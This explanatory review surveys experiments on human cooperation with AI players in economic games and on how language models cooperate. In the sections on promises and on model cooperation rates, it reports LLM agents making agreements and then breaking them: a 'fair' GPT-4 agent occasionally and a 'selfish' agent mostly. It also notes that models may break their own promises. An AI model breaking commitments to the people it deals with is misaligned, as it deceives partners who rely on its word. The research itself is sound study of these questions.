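In a public goods game, most people base their own contribution on what they expect the others to give. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, asked participants how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About three quarters gave more when the others gave more, which economists call conditional cooperation, and about one in eight gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. A conditional cooperator who expects too little from an AI player will also give too little, even without wanting to exploit it.

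Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether people cooperate differently when an AI takes part in games where players give to a common pool. *Predicting the Machine* reports that people cooperate less with AI players and are bad at predicting what those players will do. Mutzner and colleagues found that calling one player an AI made no detectable difference to cooperation.

### Larger errors about AI players

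In the first experiment of *Predicting the Machine*, 794 people played a repeated public goods game with human or AI players. Cooperative norms (shared expectations about what people do and ought to do) had less influence on participants who played with AIs. These participants also forecast the other players' behaviour less accurately, and their forecasts were biased in one direction. The abstract does not specify the size of this bias or whether participants underestimated or overestimated the AI players.

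The study's explanation is that norms sustain cooperation only when people can predict what others will do. Poor predictions could reduce cooperation in several ways. If conditional cooperators underestimated what the AI players would give, they would contribute less from the first round. If they overestimated it, they would contribute more at first and cut back only after the AI players gave less than expected. Even if predictions were right on average, contributions might fall because participants were too unsure of their predictions to act on them.

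Kandul, Micheli and colleagues had already found, in *Human control redressed* (2023), that people predicted an AI's performance less accurately than a human's in a task that involved no cooperation. In their study, 119 students in Zurich watched the first half to three quarters of recorded attempts to land a simulated spacecraft and guessed whether each attempt would succeed. They were right about 67% of the time for a human pilot and 58% for an AI, although the two pilots succeeded equally often. Always guessing "success" would have been right 60% of the time. The gap was about as large when participants did not know who was flying, so it probably came from the AI's odd technique of coming down outside the target and sliding into it. Participants did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI.

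### A better start, not faster learning

In the second experiment of *Predicting the Machine*, which had 314 participants, the researchers described the AI as either intentional or mechanical. The intentional description substantially reduced prediction errors and narrowed the difference in cooperation between AI and human players. In Lee and See's terms, it gave participants a purpose to reason from.

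The description affected participants' initial expectations but not how they revised their forecasts from round to round after feedback. In terms of the delta rule, the description changed the starting belief but not the learning rate.

An invented example shows how researchers can tell these two effects apart. Suppose an AI gives the same amount every round and participants can see what it gives. With the mechanical description, their first forecast is wrong by 30 tokens, and they correct a fifth of the remaining error after each round. An intentional description could help by cutting the first error to 10 tokens, or by doubling the learning rate to 0.4. The errors, in tokens, would be:

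| | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Average over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanical description** | 30 | 19.2 | 12.3 | 4.0 | 13.4 |
| **Better start** | 10 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| **Faster learning** | 30 | 10.8 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 7.5 |

Both changes reduce the average error, but only better initial forecasts reduce it in round one. *Predicting the Machine* found the pattern in the second row. If people learn equally fast under both descriptions, the advantage of the intentional description should shrink as the game goes on, because people who started with worse forecasts have more to correct. The description should therefore matter most in short encounters, or where people see little of what the AI does.

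Thinking of an AI as intentional can also make predictions worse. If people who think of an AI this way expect it to behave much like a person, they will predict accurately when it gives what people typically give. They might predict an AI that gives nothing more accurately if they thought of it as a machine and expected little.

The experiment also does not settle whether better predictions caused the extra cooperation. Karpus and colleagues suggested that people feel no debt to a machine whose cooperation looks like the output of a program. An intentional description might make the AI's contributions look more like a sacrifice, and people might then be more willing to reciprocate, whatever they had predicted. A further experiment could test this by keeping the mechanical description but telling participants exactly how much the AI gave in earlier groups. If poor predictions were the only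 cause of the gap in cooperation, that information should close it.

### One bot among three people

Mutzner and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that an AI label would lower contributions. Their 236 participants, recruited online, played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot. The researchers told 122 of them that the fourth player was an AI and 114 that it was a human. They also varied the bot's strategy without telling participants. Some bots gave all 100 tokens in every round, some gave nothing, and some matched the group's average contribution from the previous round.

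Average contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, with little difference between the labels. Participants who thought they were playing with an AI gave 0.4 fewer tokens on average (90% confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more).

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen size. They chose five tokens, and the data ruled out any larger difference. They had not preregistered this test. A small effect of the label also remains possible, because five tokens is about a quarter of a standard deviation of participants' average contributions.

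Forty-four participants said they had doubted the description of their group. Excluding them raised the main regression model's estimate of how much more people gave in human-labelled groups from 1.1 to 3.1 tokens, but the larger estimate could still easily be due to chance.

In the same model, what players had given in the previous round did predict contributions. A participant gave about 0.14 tokens more for every extra token the others had given in that round, and 0.28 more for every extra token the participant had given. By these estimates, a participant's own previous contribution mattered twice as much, token for token, as the others' contributions, although Mutzner and colleagues call the group's behaviour the strongest predictor.

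Participants' contributions differed by only a few tokens across the bot's strategies, even though a bot that gives everything puts 100 more tokens into the pool each round than one that gives nothing. A likely reason is that participants saw only the group's total.

### Average contributions and responsiveness

The equivalence test concerns how much people gave on average. *Predicting the Machine* also reports that norms had less influence on people who played with AIs. The closest measure in the study by Mutzner and colleagues is how strongly participants responded to the others' previous contributions, and their evidence on this is much less precise.

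The estimated response was 0.14 tokens per token in AI-labelled groups and 0.12 in human-labelled ones, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide. If the true figure for AI-labelled groups is 0.14, the figure for human-labelled groups could be anything from about zero to 0.25. At the upper end, people would respond almost 80% more strongly when they thought everyone was human. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the model treats the 236 participants as independent, although they made up only about 80 groups of three whose members had been reacting to one another for ten rounds.

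Participants' opinions about norms were similar under both labels. On a four-point scale of social appropriateness, they rated giving nothing at 1.3, giving half at 3.2, and giving three quarters or everything at about 3.5. Under both labels, they thought people ought to give between four and five tokens more than the group gave.

Participants in AI-labelled groups did agree slightly less on the questionnaire that they had aligned their behaviour with what the group expected, which hints at a weaker norm. But this was the only general question about trust, fairness, cohesion or pressure that showed a significant difference, so the result may be due to chance. These participants considered the AI fair, trustworthy and part of the team, but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate.

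### A forecast for the group, not for the AI

When Mutzner and colleagues asked participants afterwards what the others had contributed, the answers were 0.3 tokens too high in AI-labelled groups and 0.8 too low in human-labelled ones.

This does not contradict the prediction gap in *Predicting the Machine*, because the question was about the group as a whole. Someone who overestimated the AI by 20 tokens and judged the two people correctly would overestimate the average of all three by only about seven tokens.

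Asking participants for a forecast in every round might also change how they play. The question could draw their attention to the AI and make them treat it differently, whereas players who see only a total have little reason to think about any one member. Earlier experiments with human players have had mixed results on whether belief questions raise or lower contributions, so it's hard to say how much this matters. But it can't be the only reason some studies find lower cooperation with AI players, because other researchers have found the same in an ordinary public goods game with no forecasting task.

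### How many of the players are machines

That game comes from Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds in groups of four. Every player was human, but in some groups the researchers told participants that their three partners were all machines. The machine penalty therefore cannot come from anything real machines did. It may partly reinforce itself. If four people each give a little less because they believe the others are machines, each also sees a lower total and has another reason to give less.

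The researchers varied the feedback as well. In one version participants saw only how much the group had produced, and in another they saw each player's contribution. Set beside the study by Mutzner and colleagues, the results look like this:

| Study | Partners described as machines | Feedback | Difference from all-human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutzner and colleagues | 1 of 3 | Group total | None detected |
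| Makovi and colleagues | 1 or 2 of 3 | Group total | None detected |
| Makovi and colleagues | 3 of 3 | Group total | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens lower |
| Makovi and colleagues | 3 of 3 | Each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 tokens lower |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the two studies' tokens are not directly comparable.

The share of machines in the group looks like a better explanation than feedback for why people ignored the AI label. Mutzner and colleagues mainly credit feedback, arguing that people could not trace any contribution to the AI. But Makovi and colleagues found a machine penalty even when participants saw only group totals, and showing individual contributions did not clearly change it. With one or two other humans in the group, a participant who gives tokens to the pool benefits other people and may feel bound by the usual norms among them. When the other three members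 are all machines, no other person is there to benefit or disapprove.

This explanation is tentative, because Makovi and colleagues included the groups with one or two machines only as an exploratory addition. Feedback might also matter more in mixed groups than in groups of supposed machines. When all three partners are machines, participants can tell from the total what the machines gave together, but when only one is, they need individual feedback to tell what it gave. Neither experiment combined a single AI with visible individual contributions, where a label should be most likely to make a difference in a mainly human group.

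The abstract of *Predicting the Machine* doesn't give the number of AI players or the type of feedback. If participants played only with AIs, its results would fit those of Makovi and colleagues. If they played with one AI and several people, a similar drop in cooperation would be harder to reconcile with the other two studies.

When players could reward one another, those who believed their partners were machines tended to lower their next contribution after receiving two or three rewards in a round, while those who believed their partners were human kept theirs steady. Makovi and colleagues interpret the reductions as tests of whether a smaller contribution would still earn rewards. Someone unsure of a machine's rules might do this, but someone who wanted to exploit the machine would behave in much the same way. The difference between the two groups disappeared when players could punish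 as well as reward.

### Weaker norms without worse predictions

Contributions can also fall when predictions barely change. Atella-Suri and Kube compared two sets of about 80 people who played a public goods game once, in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Nobody in the first set could consult an AI. People in the second set could not either, but they knew that others in their group might. All the players were human, so the AI was at most an adviser. The researchers paid participants for accurate predictions and asked what they thought others considered appropriate:

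| Average, in tokens | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Own contribution** | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| **Predicted contribution of others** | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| **What others consider appropriate** | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Contributions and the perceived norm each fell by about two tokens, while predictions fell by only half a token. Participants also felt less close to group members who might be using AI.

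The sample is too small to rule out a larger change in predictions. Based on the published standard deviations, the change could be anywhere from a fall of about 2.1 tokens to a rise of about 1.1. The fall in contributions is only just significant on a one-sided test. Stronger evidence comes from the task in which participants stated what they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Conditional cooperators responded less strongly to the others' contributions when those others might be using AI, and poor forecasts cannot explain this because the task required no predictions.

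Good forecasts would have been difficult anyway. The researchers asked two chatbots for advice on the game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving everything in 54 runs and nothing in 43.

The same participants then played a weakest-link game, in which the lowest effort by any member determines what the group project pays. Even a selfish player should match the lowest effort they expect from the others, so predictions matter to everyone, not just conditional cooperators. In this game, participants did expect less effort from others who might use AI, by about 2.0 hours out of a possible 20, and they reduced their own effort by 2.2 hours.

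## What people expect of language models and what the models do

Some people expect language models to reason better than humans, and a few also expect them to be more cooperative. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports both expectations among 72 students in April 2024. The students played several versions of a guessing game, the p-beauty contest, first against one another and then against ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

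### A guessing game against two chatbots

Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. The target is two thirds of the average, and whoever is closest to it wins £3, which players share if they tie. Since the average can't be above 100, the target can't be above 67, so nobody has a reason to choose a higher number. If all three players see this, the average can't be above 67 either, which puts the target at 44 or less. Repeating the argument brings the limit down to 30, then 20, and eventually zero. Zero is the game's equilibrium because if everyone chooses it, nobody can do better by switching. Choosing zero often loses against people, because most of them stop after a step or two of this reasoning and somebody with a fairly low number ends up closer to the target.

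The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Three of them (4.2%) chose zero against people, compared with 11 (15.3%) against the models. Practice may explain part of the difference, since the game against the models always came later. In the three sessions where students had played other versions before the comparable game against people, the average gap was four points instead of six and could be due to chance. Students still chose zero about three times as often against the models, though with so few students this difference was not quite statistically significant.

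Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said that a model could reason its way to zero or would know similar tasks. Four cited cooperation, saying the models would choose zero so that all the winners could share the prize. This expectation is strange because the prize is £3 however many people share it, and all three players would share it if they chose the same number, whatever that number was.

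Both models chose 50. Claude described 50 as a balance between guessing too high and too low, while ChatGPT's explanation confused the game with a different one. The students who expected zero had therefore greatly overestimated the models' reasoning, but they still won the whole prize, because two players at 50 and one at zero produce a target of 22, which is closer to zero. Any other number below 50 would also have won. An experimenter who looked only at the students' earnings would have concluded that they understood the models very well.

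Barak and Costa-Gomes measured an over-estimate of the models' reasoning, not of their cooperativeness. The game has no cooperative move, so they could not check whether the four students were right about how cooperative the models were. They also asked students for their reasons but not what numbers they expected the models to choose, and they prompted each model only once. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, were already old at the time. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a later experiment in which leading models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for humans, so a student who expected zero from those models would have been much less wrong.

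### Expecting a selfish machine

A much larger study found that people expected too little of AI in games that do have a cooperative move. Dvorak and colleagues, who found that people believed less in an AI's kindness than in a human's, had more than 3,000 participants play five two-player games. As Petrova (2026) describes in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, one player in each pair could, or had to, let ChatGPT decide for them, but both humans still received the money. When participants knew that ChatGPT was deciding, they trusted and cooperated less in all five games, so both sides earned less.

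ChatGPT's choices were mostly cooperative and generous, and usually aimed at the highest total payout. Participants had expected it to be more selfish than a human. The Stag Hunt gives the clearest evidence that this expectation affected their choices, because a player in that game gains nothing by defecting against a cooperative partner. Participants assumed ChatGPT would not cooperate and chose the smaller, safe payoff.

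The exception was a game in which both players had to pick the same item from a list, such as a planet, without communicating. ChatGPT rarely picked the most popular answer. Anyone who expected it to choose like a typical person would have overestimated how well they could coordinate with it, even though both players had the same interests.

Participants who weren't sure whether they faced a human or ChatGPT behaved as they did with humans, so the others were reacting to knowing that an AI was deciding. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, the lack of a human beneficiary mattered, but it is unlikely to explain the reaction here because a person always received the money. Most participants came from the United Kingdom. They met each partner only once, so they had no chance to learn that ChatGPT was more generous than they thought.

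In an experiment at the University of Bonn, Atella-Suri and Kube predicted that people would contribute less to the common pool when others might consult an AI, and contributions did fall. They also predicted that effort in the weakest-link game would rise, because AI advice should help people see that everyone gains from high effort, but effort fell too.

The beauty contest has a single equilibrium, so a player who expects good reasoning from the others knows what to choose. In the weakest-link game, any effort level is an equilibrium if everybody chooses it. A player who expects the others to reason well cannot infer from that which level they will pick, so the Bonn participants could have thought highly of AI reasoning and still expected low effort.

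Whether participants expected too much or too little depends on which AI the others used, because the two chatbots the researchers consulted gave very different advice. The table compares participants' predictions about the others with the average if everyone followed one chatbot's advice. The limits on that average are calculated from how often each chatbot recommended 0 or the maximum of 20.

| | Predicted by participants | Following ChatGPT 5.3 Instant | Following Gemini 3 Fast |
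|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods game, tokens** | 7.3 | at most 1.0 | at least 10.8 |
| **Weakest-link game, hours** | 9.4 | at most 3.8 | at least 19.0 |

The same prediction would have been much too high for a group of ChatGPT users and too low for a group of Gemini users. Real groups would probably fall in between, since people don't always ask for advice or take it.

### What people think a model ought to do

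High expectations can also be moral standards rather than predictions. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied these standards in two experiments with a total of 2,658 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States. In the first, participants rated how appropriate it was for someone dividing £10 to give another person each whole-pound amount from £0 to £10. Half rated the choices of a human, and half rated those of a language model acting for a human. To discourage participants from reporting only their personal taste, the researchers paid them for matching the most common rating.

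Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both humans and models. But they rated eight of the 11 possible splits as less appropriate when a model made them. The drop was larger for splits that favoured the model's user, which suggests that people are less forgiving of selfishness when a model acts on someone's behalf. Even the equal split scored about 0.2 lower for models, on a scale from −1 to 1. Unfairness can't easily explain that drop, so participants may simply have disliked handing such a decision to a machine.

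The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Participants thought it more acceptable to reject a generous offer from a model than the same offer from a human. They had no clear objection to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

The ratings suggest that people may give a model less credit than a human for the same fair offer, even when they predicted the offer correctly. None of this evidence shows that people overestimate models, because a person might believe that a model ought to give half and still predict that it will give nothing.

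### How often the models cooperate

To show that people over-estimate how often a model cooperates, a study must compare their predictions with that model's actual cooperation rate in the same game. Researchers have measured many cooperation rates, mostly by having models play against each other or against simple programs. These rates show which expectations could be right, although models may behave differently with people.

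In games played only once, recent models hardly cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller Qwen model almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it still kept its money in about 80% of public goods games. Someone who expected the newer models to cooperate as often as people do would have overestimated all of them.

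However, the experimenters had told every model to maximise its own points, which in a single Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. Under the same instruction, cooperation became common when the game continued with the same partner. Mutual defection earned 1 point per round and mutual cooperation earned 2. The average payoff rose from 1.10 in single games to 1.77 in repeated ones, and reached about 1.84 when the models could first agree on payments to each other that depended on their moves. Changing partners every round and showing each model its partner's record was much less effective.

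Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave the models no such goal and found large differences between them. The study tested 25 models in ten cooperation games, most of them lasting ten rounds. Some of the cooperation rates were:

| Developer | Smaller models, oldest first | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o Mini 50%, GPT-4.1 Mini 39%, GPT-5 Mini 6% | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.4 48% |
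| **Google** | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%, Gemini 3 Flash 57% | Gemini 3 Pro 56% |
| **Anthropic** | Claude Haiku 4.5 40% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69%, Claude Opus 4.6 72% |

GPT-5 Nano had the lowest cooperation rate, 1.5%, compared with about 37% for people in Prisoner's Dilemmas played once. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected in single games, but both models cooperated in most rounds here. A prediction of 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been close to its rate here but far too high for the single games.

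Smaller models with published weights can be more cooperative than people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several such models with humans. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when their partners kept changing. A Qwen model cooperated in every round with both kinds of partner, and a Gemma model's rate fell only from 93% to 88% when partners changed. Someone who expected Gemma to cooperate with changing partners as often as people do would have underestimated its rate by about 60 percentage points.

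### The same model in different conditions

Even a single model's cooperation rate depends partly on how the other player behaves. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after its opponent had defected. Its overall rate was 72%, but a person who always cooperates should expect considerably more cooperation than that, and one who keeps defecting should expect almost none. By contrast, GPT-5 Nano cooperated in about 2% of rounds even after its opponent had cooperated.

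People can also mispredict what a model will do in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. A person who judged it by the first nine rounds would have over-estimated its cooperation in the tenth and had no later round in which to adjust. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of them, so someone who expected human behaviour from both models would have over-estimated Gemini and under-estimated Claude. The models' figures are rough, because Affonso ran the larger models only once for each combination of game and opponent.

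A model's memory can also affect how often it cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, cooperated in 99% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it saw one past round, 59% when it saw ten and 25% when it saw 80. People who judge a model by a short trial could therefore greatly overestimate how often it will cooperate when it can see a long history. In the same tests, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round regardless of memory. Yet Affonso found that it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 22% after its opponent had defected. The two results cover different sets of games and opponents, and they show that knowing which model one is dealing with may not be enough to predict what it will do.

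### Do stronger models cooperate less?

People often claim that language models become less cooperative as they become more capable. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less in public goods games, and Li and Shirado reported the same tendency. Whether this holds more widely depends on whether "more capable" means reasoning before answering, being larger, or being newer.

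Reasoning and non-reasoning models no longer differ as clearly as they did in how much they cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected in single games whether its reasoning was on or off, and that the Qwen model, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. They suggest that developers may now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. In Affonso's repeated games, turning on reasoning lowered cooperation by no more than two percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

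Larger models, if anything, cooperated more. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 39% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano 15%. The gap between Claude Haiku and Claude Opus is even larger, but it is harder to interpret because Affonso had the small models play each other as well as simple programs, while the largest played only the programs. The opponent greatly affects how often a model that returns cooperation will cooperate.

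OpenAI's small models became less cooperative with each generation tested, while Google's became more cooperative. These two trends are the fairest comparison in the study because all the models involved faced the same kinds of opponent. Newer models therefore do not always cooperate less than older ones, although they do in the single games in *CoopEval*.

A model that is better at earning points should cooperate less in some games and more in others, since it makes sense to defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperate in a long one. In *CoopEval*, the models' stated reasons for cooperating were mostly self-interested. To predict whether such a model will cooperate, a person who knows it is capable also needs to know what its user has asked it to do and whether they will interact with it again.

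### When a belief outlasts the model it came from

Suppose someone plays many games with GPT-4o Mini and correctly learns that it cooperates about half the time. If GPT-5 Mini then replaces it and the person's belief does not change, they will overestimate how often the new model cooperates by 44 percentage points. Affonso warns that a company making this switch would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently", but the study's own figures imply that the defection rate less than doubles, from 50% to 94%. Even so, the change could make trusting the model a losing choice. In the trust game that Karpus and colleagues used, ending the game at once would earn 30 points. If the models cooperated at these rates as second players, passing the decision to the old model would earn 35 points on average, and passing it to the new one would earn about four.

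People can easily miss a change of model because they often know only the product's name. Barak and Costa-Gomes told their students in 2024 that they were playing against ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. When ChatGPT gave advice in the Bonn study two years later, it ran on GPT-5.3 Instant. Participants who learned to prefer generous GPT-4o bots in the partner-choice game might expect too much from a later OpenAI model, because GPT-5.2 rarely cooperated in single games.

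In a repeated game, people can correct such an overestimate fairly quickly. If they learn by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2, an error of 44 points would shrink to about 14 after five rounds. In a single game they have no chance to learn, and may have little to go on except the model's own promises, which it may break.

Under-estimates can last longer. A person who learned to expect 8% cooperation from Gemini 2.0 Flash would under-estimate Gemini 3 Flash's cooperation by nearly 50 percentage points. As the first player in the trust game, they would keep ending the game before the model could move, so they would never learn how often it cooperates.

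## AI partners that make promises and sometimes break them

People who have just met an AI partner have no record of its choices, but if it can talk, it can tell them what it intends to do. According to research that Anwar and Georgalos review, talking before the game is one of the most reliable ways to raise cooperation between humans. Promises in these games are not binding, so their value as evidence depends on how often the partner keeps them.

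### A robot that gives its word

*Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (Cominelli, Feri and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test in which 162 students in Pisa played a trust game. The student moved first and could either stop, which left each player with €5, or continue. The second player could then take €14 and leave the student nothing, or take €10 and roll a die, which gave the student €12 unless it landed on one. A student who got nothing therefore couldn't tell whether the second player had broken a promise or rolled a one.

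The second player was a lifelike humanoid robot, a talking box or an actress. Before the student chose, the second player either promised to roll the die or said something noncommittal. More students continued after a promise than after a noncommittal remark (84% vs. 76% with the robot, 79% vs. 74% with the box and 68% vs. 54% with the actress). With only about 50 to 60 students per partner, all three differences could be due to chance.

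Cominelli and colleagues conclude that a robot's promise works on people who see the robot as humanlike. Among the students who rated it as highly humanlike, all ten who heard a promise continued, as did 11 of the 13 who heard none. These groups are very small. The students also rated the robot after the game, so some may have thought it more humanlike because they had decided to trust it.

### Three agents with different aims

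The robot could only repeat prepared sentences, but a language model can negotiate. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students at Chinese universities each play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner every round. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to the other.

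Some students played with one another, and the rest played with agents running on GPT-4. The agents' instructions differed only in a short description of their character. The cooperative agent aimed to maximise both players' payoffs, while the selfish agent aimed to maximise only its own. The fair agent also aimed to maximise its own payoff, but it was described as caring about fairness and the other player, though less than about itself. The researchers didn't tell any agent to cooperate, or to make, keep or break promises.

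Half of the students knew whether they were playing with humans or with "intelligent machines". The table shows their results, taken from an earlier version of the paper, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*. An agreement means both players had said they would cooperate. The last column shows students' guesses, made for a bonus, of how often the other students cooperated.

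| Partner | Rounds with an agreement | Partner kept it | Student kept it | Students' overall cooperation, compared with human pairs | Estimated cooperation of other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 75.5% | 54.8% | 54.8% | – | 37.2% |
| **Fair agent** | 87.5% | 90.4% | 43.2% | 3.8 points lower | 53.6% |
| **Cooperative agent** | 81.1% | 100% | 31.8% | 16.9 points lower | 38.6% |
| **Selfish agent** | 79.7% | 28.3% | 20.8% | 26.5 points lower | 22.4% |

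Only the fair agent drew about as much cooperation as a human partner. Students broke more than two thirds of their agreements with the cooperative agent, even though it never broke one. All three agents were good at getting students to agree, so fluent conversation was not enough to secure their cooperation.

Students' actual behavior provides a rough check on the estimates in the last column. Judging by the agreement figures and the gaps between groups, students cooperated in 43% to 54% of rounds in human pairs and in 39% to 50% with the fair agent. People in human pairs seem to have underestimated one another's cooperation, while those who played with the fair agent seem to have overestimated how well others treated it. Students picked their estimates from bands 20 points wide, so the averages are imprecise.

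### Why the generous agent drew less cooperation

Money can't explain the fair agent's advantage, because its broken promises made the gain from defecting slightly larger than it was with the agent that always kept its word. Against a partner who is sure to cooperate, defecting earns 80 points instead of 70, a gain of 10. Against a partner who keeps nine agreements out of ten, defecting earns about 76 points on average instead of 64, a gain of about 12.

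Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agent prompted what economists call strong reciprocity, where people cooperate even when it leaves them worse off, but stop when others don't cooperate. Experts who read the agents' reasoning judged that the fair agent broke agreements mainly because it feared being let down or ending up with less than the other player, motives most people would recognise. An agent that always cooperates behaves less like a person, and students may have felt that the usual rules did not apply to it.

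The students' opinions of the agents fit this account fairly well. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the cooperative agent's trustworthiness at 2.4, the fair agent's at 1.5 and other students' at −0.6. They trusted the cooperative agent most but still defected against it, which looks like the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found. They also thought it less intelligent than the fair agent. Across the three agents, students who considered their partners intelligent cooperated more, whereas perceived trustworthiness made no clear difference.

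The best predictor of a student's cooperation was their estimate of how much other students cooperated. Students who played with the cooperative agent were split between expecting others to return its generosity and expecting them to take advantage of it. If people look to one another to learn how to treat a new kind of partner, an agent that anybody can safely exploit may leave them without a clear norm. But students gave these estimates after playing, and those who had defected had a motive to believe that everyone else did the same.

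It is less certain that the broken promises themselves helped. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for all three agents. On that curve, students' cooperation rises from about 32% with an agent that breaks no promises to a peak of about 37% with one that breaks 18%, then falls. The rise is small and comes largely from comparing different agents, whose messages also differed. Students who played with the fair agent saw, on average, fewer than one broken agreement in ten rounds, so some saw none. A better test would keep the cooperative agent's messages the same and make it defect in a few randomly chosen rounds.

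People would also find it hard to predict how often a "fair" agent breaks its agreements. When the researchers had agents play one another, the fair agent broke about 4% of its agreements on GPT-4 and about 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although its character description was the same on both.

### How far the fair agent overcame the machine penalty

The fair agent brought cooperation close to the human level by getting more agreements, which made up for students breaking a larger share of them. Students in human pairs agreed to cooperate and then did so in 41% of rounds, compared with 38% for students paired with the fair agent. If the fair agent had reached agreements only as often as humans did, and students had kept the same share of them, the 38% would have been about 33%. People still felt less bound by a promise to a machine. Similarly, among students who thought that about half of the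 others cooperated, those in human pairs cooperated more than those who played with any of the agents.

The study also can't rule out a moderate machine penalty. The confidence interval for the difference between the fair agent and human partners runs from 13 points lower to 5 points higher. A 13-point penalty would be as large as the one Karpus and colleagues measured in the United States with an AI that could not talk.

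Some of the fair agent's advantage over the cooperative one could also come from differences between the student populations. According to the session list in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, the students who knowingly played with the fair agent were in Xi'an, while the other three groups in the table were in Kunming.

The other half of the students were told only that their partner might be a human or a machine. In this half, the human pairs and the fair agent's group were both in Xi'an, and their cooperation rates differed by two points, which supports the claim that the fair agent did about as well as a human. The claim that it did better than the cooperative agent looks weaker, because students cooperated only four points less with the cooperative agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students could mostly tell when their partner was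 a machine, so not being told probably doesn't fully explain the smaller gap.

### Repeated games with GPT-5.2

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, nobody met the same partner twice, so a student had nothing to lose by breaking a promise. Anwar and Georgalos studied repeated games, in which the partner can respond in later rounds. In their laboratory at Lancaster University, 180 people each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with GPT-5.2, and another 54 played with other people. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. The AI started each game with no memory of earlier ones. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing.

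Some participants could chat freely with the AI before the first round of each game, some before every round and some not at all. The human pairs chatted before every round. This is how often participants cooperated:

| Partner and chat | All rounds | First rounds | Later rounds | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI, no chat** | 48.9% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 54.8% |
| **AI, chat before the first round** | 84.1% | 91.5% | 81.8% | 84.0% |
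| **AI, chat before every round** | 84.7% | 88.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| **Human, chat before every round** | 76.3% | 82.8% | 74.3% | 80.0% |

A single conversation at the start raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. Cooperation with the AI was high from the first game and hardly changed over the seven games, while cooperation between humans started lower and nearly caught up. People who could talk to their partner before every round cooperated eight percentage points more with the AI than with a human. This difference was borderline statistically significant and had shrunk to three points by the last three games.

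In the first version of the study, Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs of their own, so they compared 126 people who talked to GPT-5.2 with 108 people from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler. The human pairs eventually cooperated almost all the time, while cooperation with the AI levelled off at about 82%, and they concluded that people did not develop the same trust in the AI. An important difference was that players in the older experiment received a signal of their partner's move that was wrong 10% of the time. When the AI was compared with human pairs from the same laboratory playing under the same rules, its disadvantage disappeared.

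People showed no machine penalty when they could chat, but the experiment doesn't show that chat removed one, because it included no human pairs who could not chat. Without chat, people might have cooperated just as little with each other as with machines.

### Promises kept and threats half kept

Before the first round, GPT-5.2 committed to a choice in 97.5% of chats and threatened to punish defection in 95.5%, compared with 39% and 11% for its human partners. It announced that it would play tit for tat in about half of the chats. Human pairs hardly ever stated a rule, and their typical contribution was two words long.

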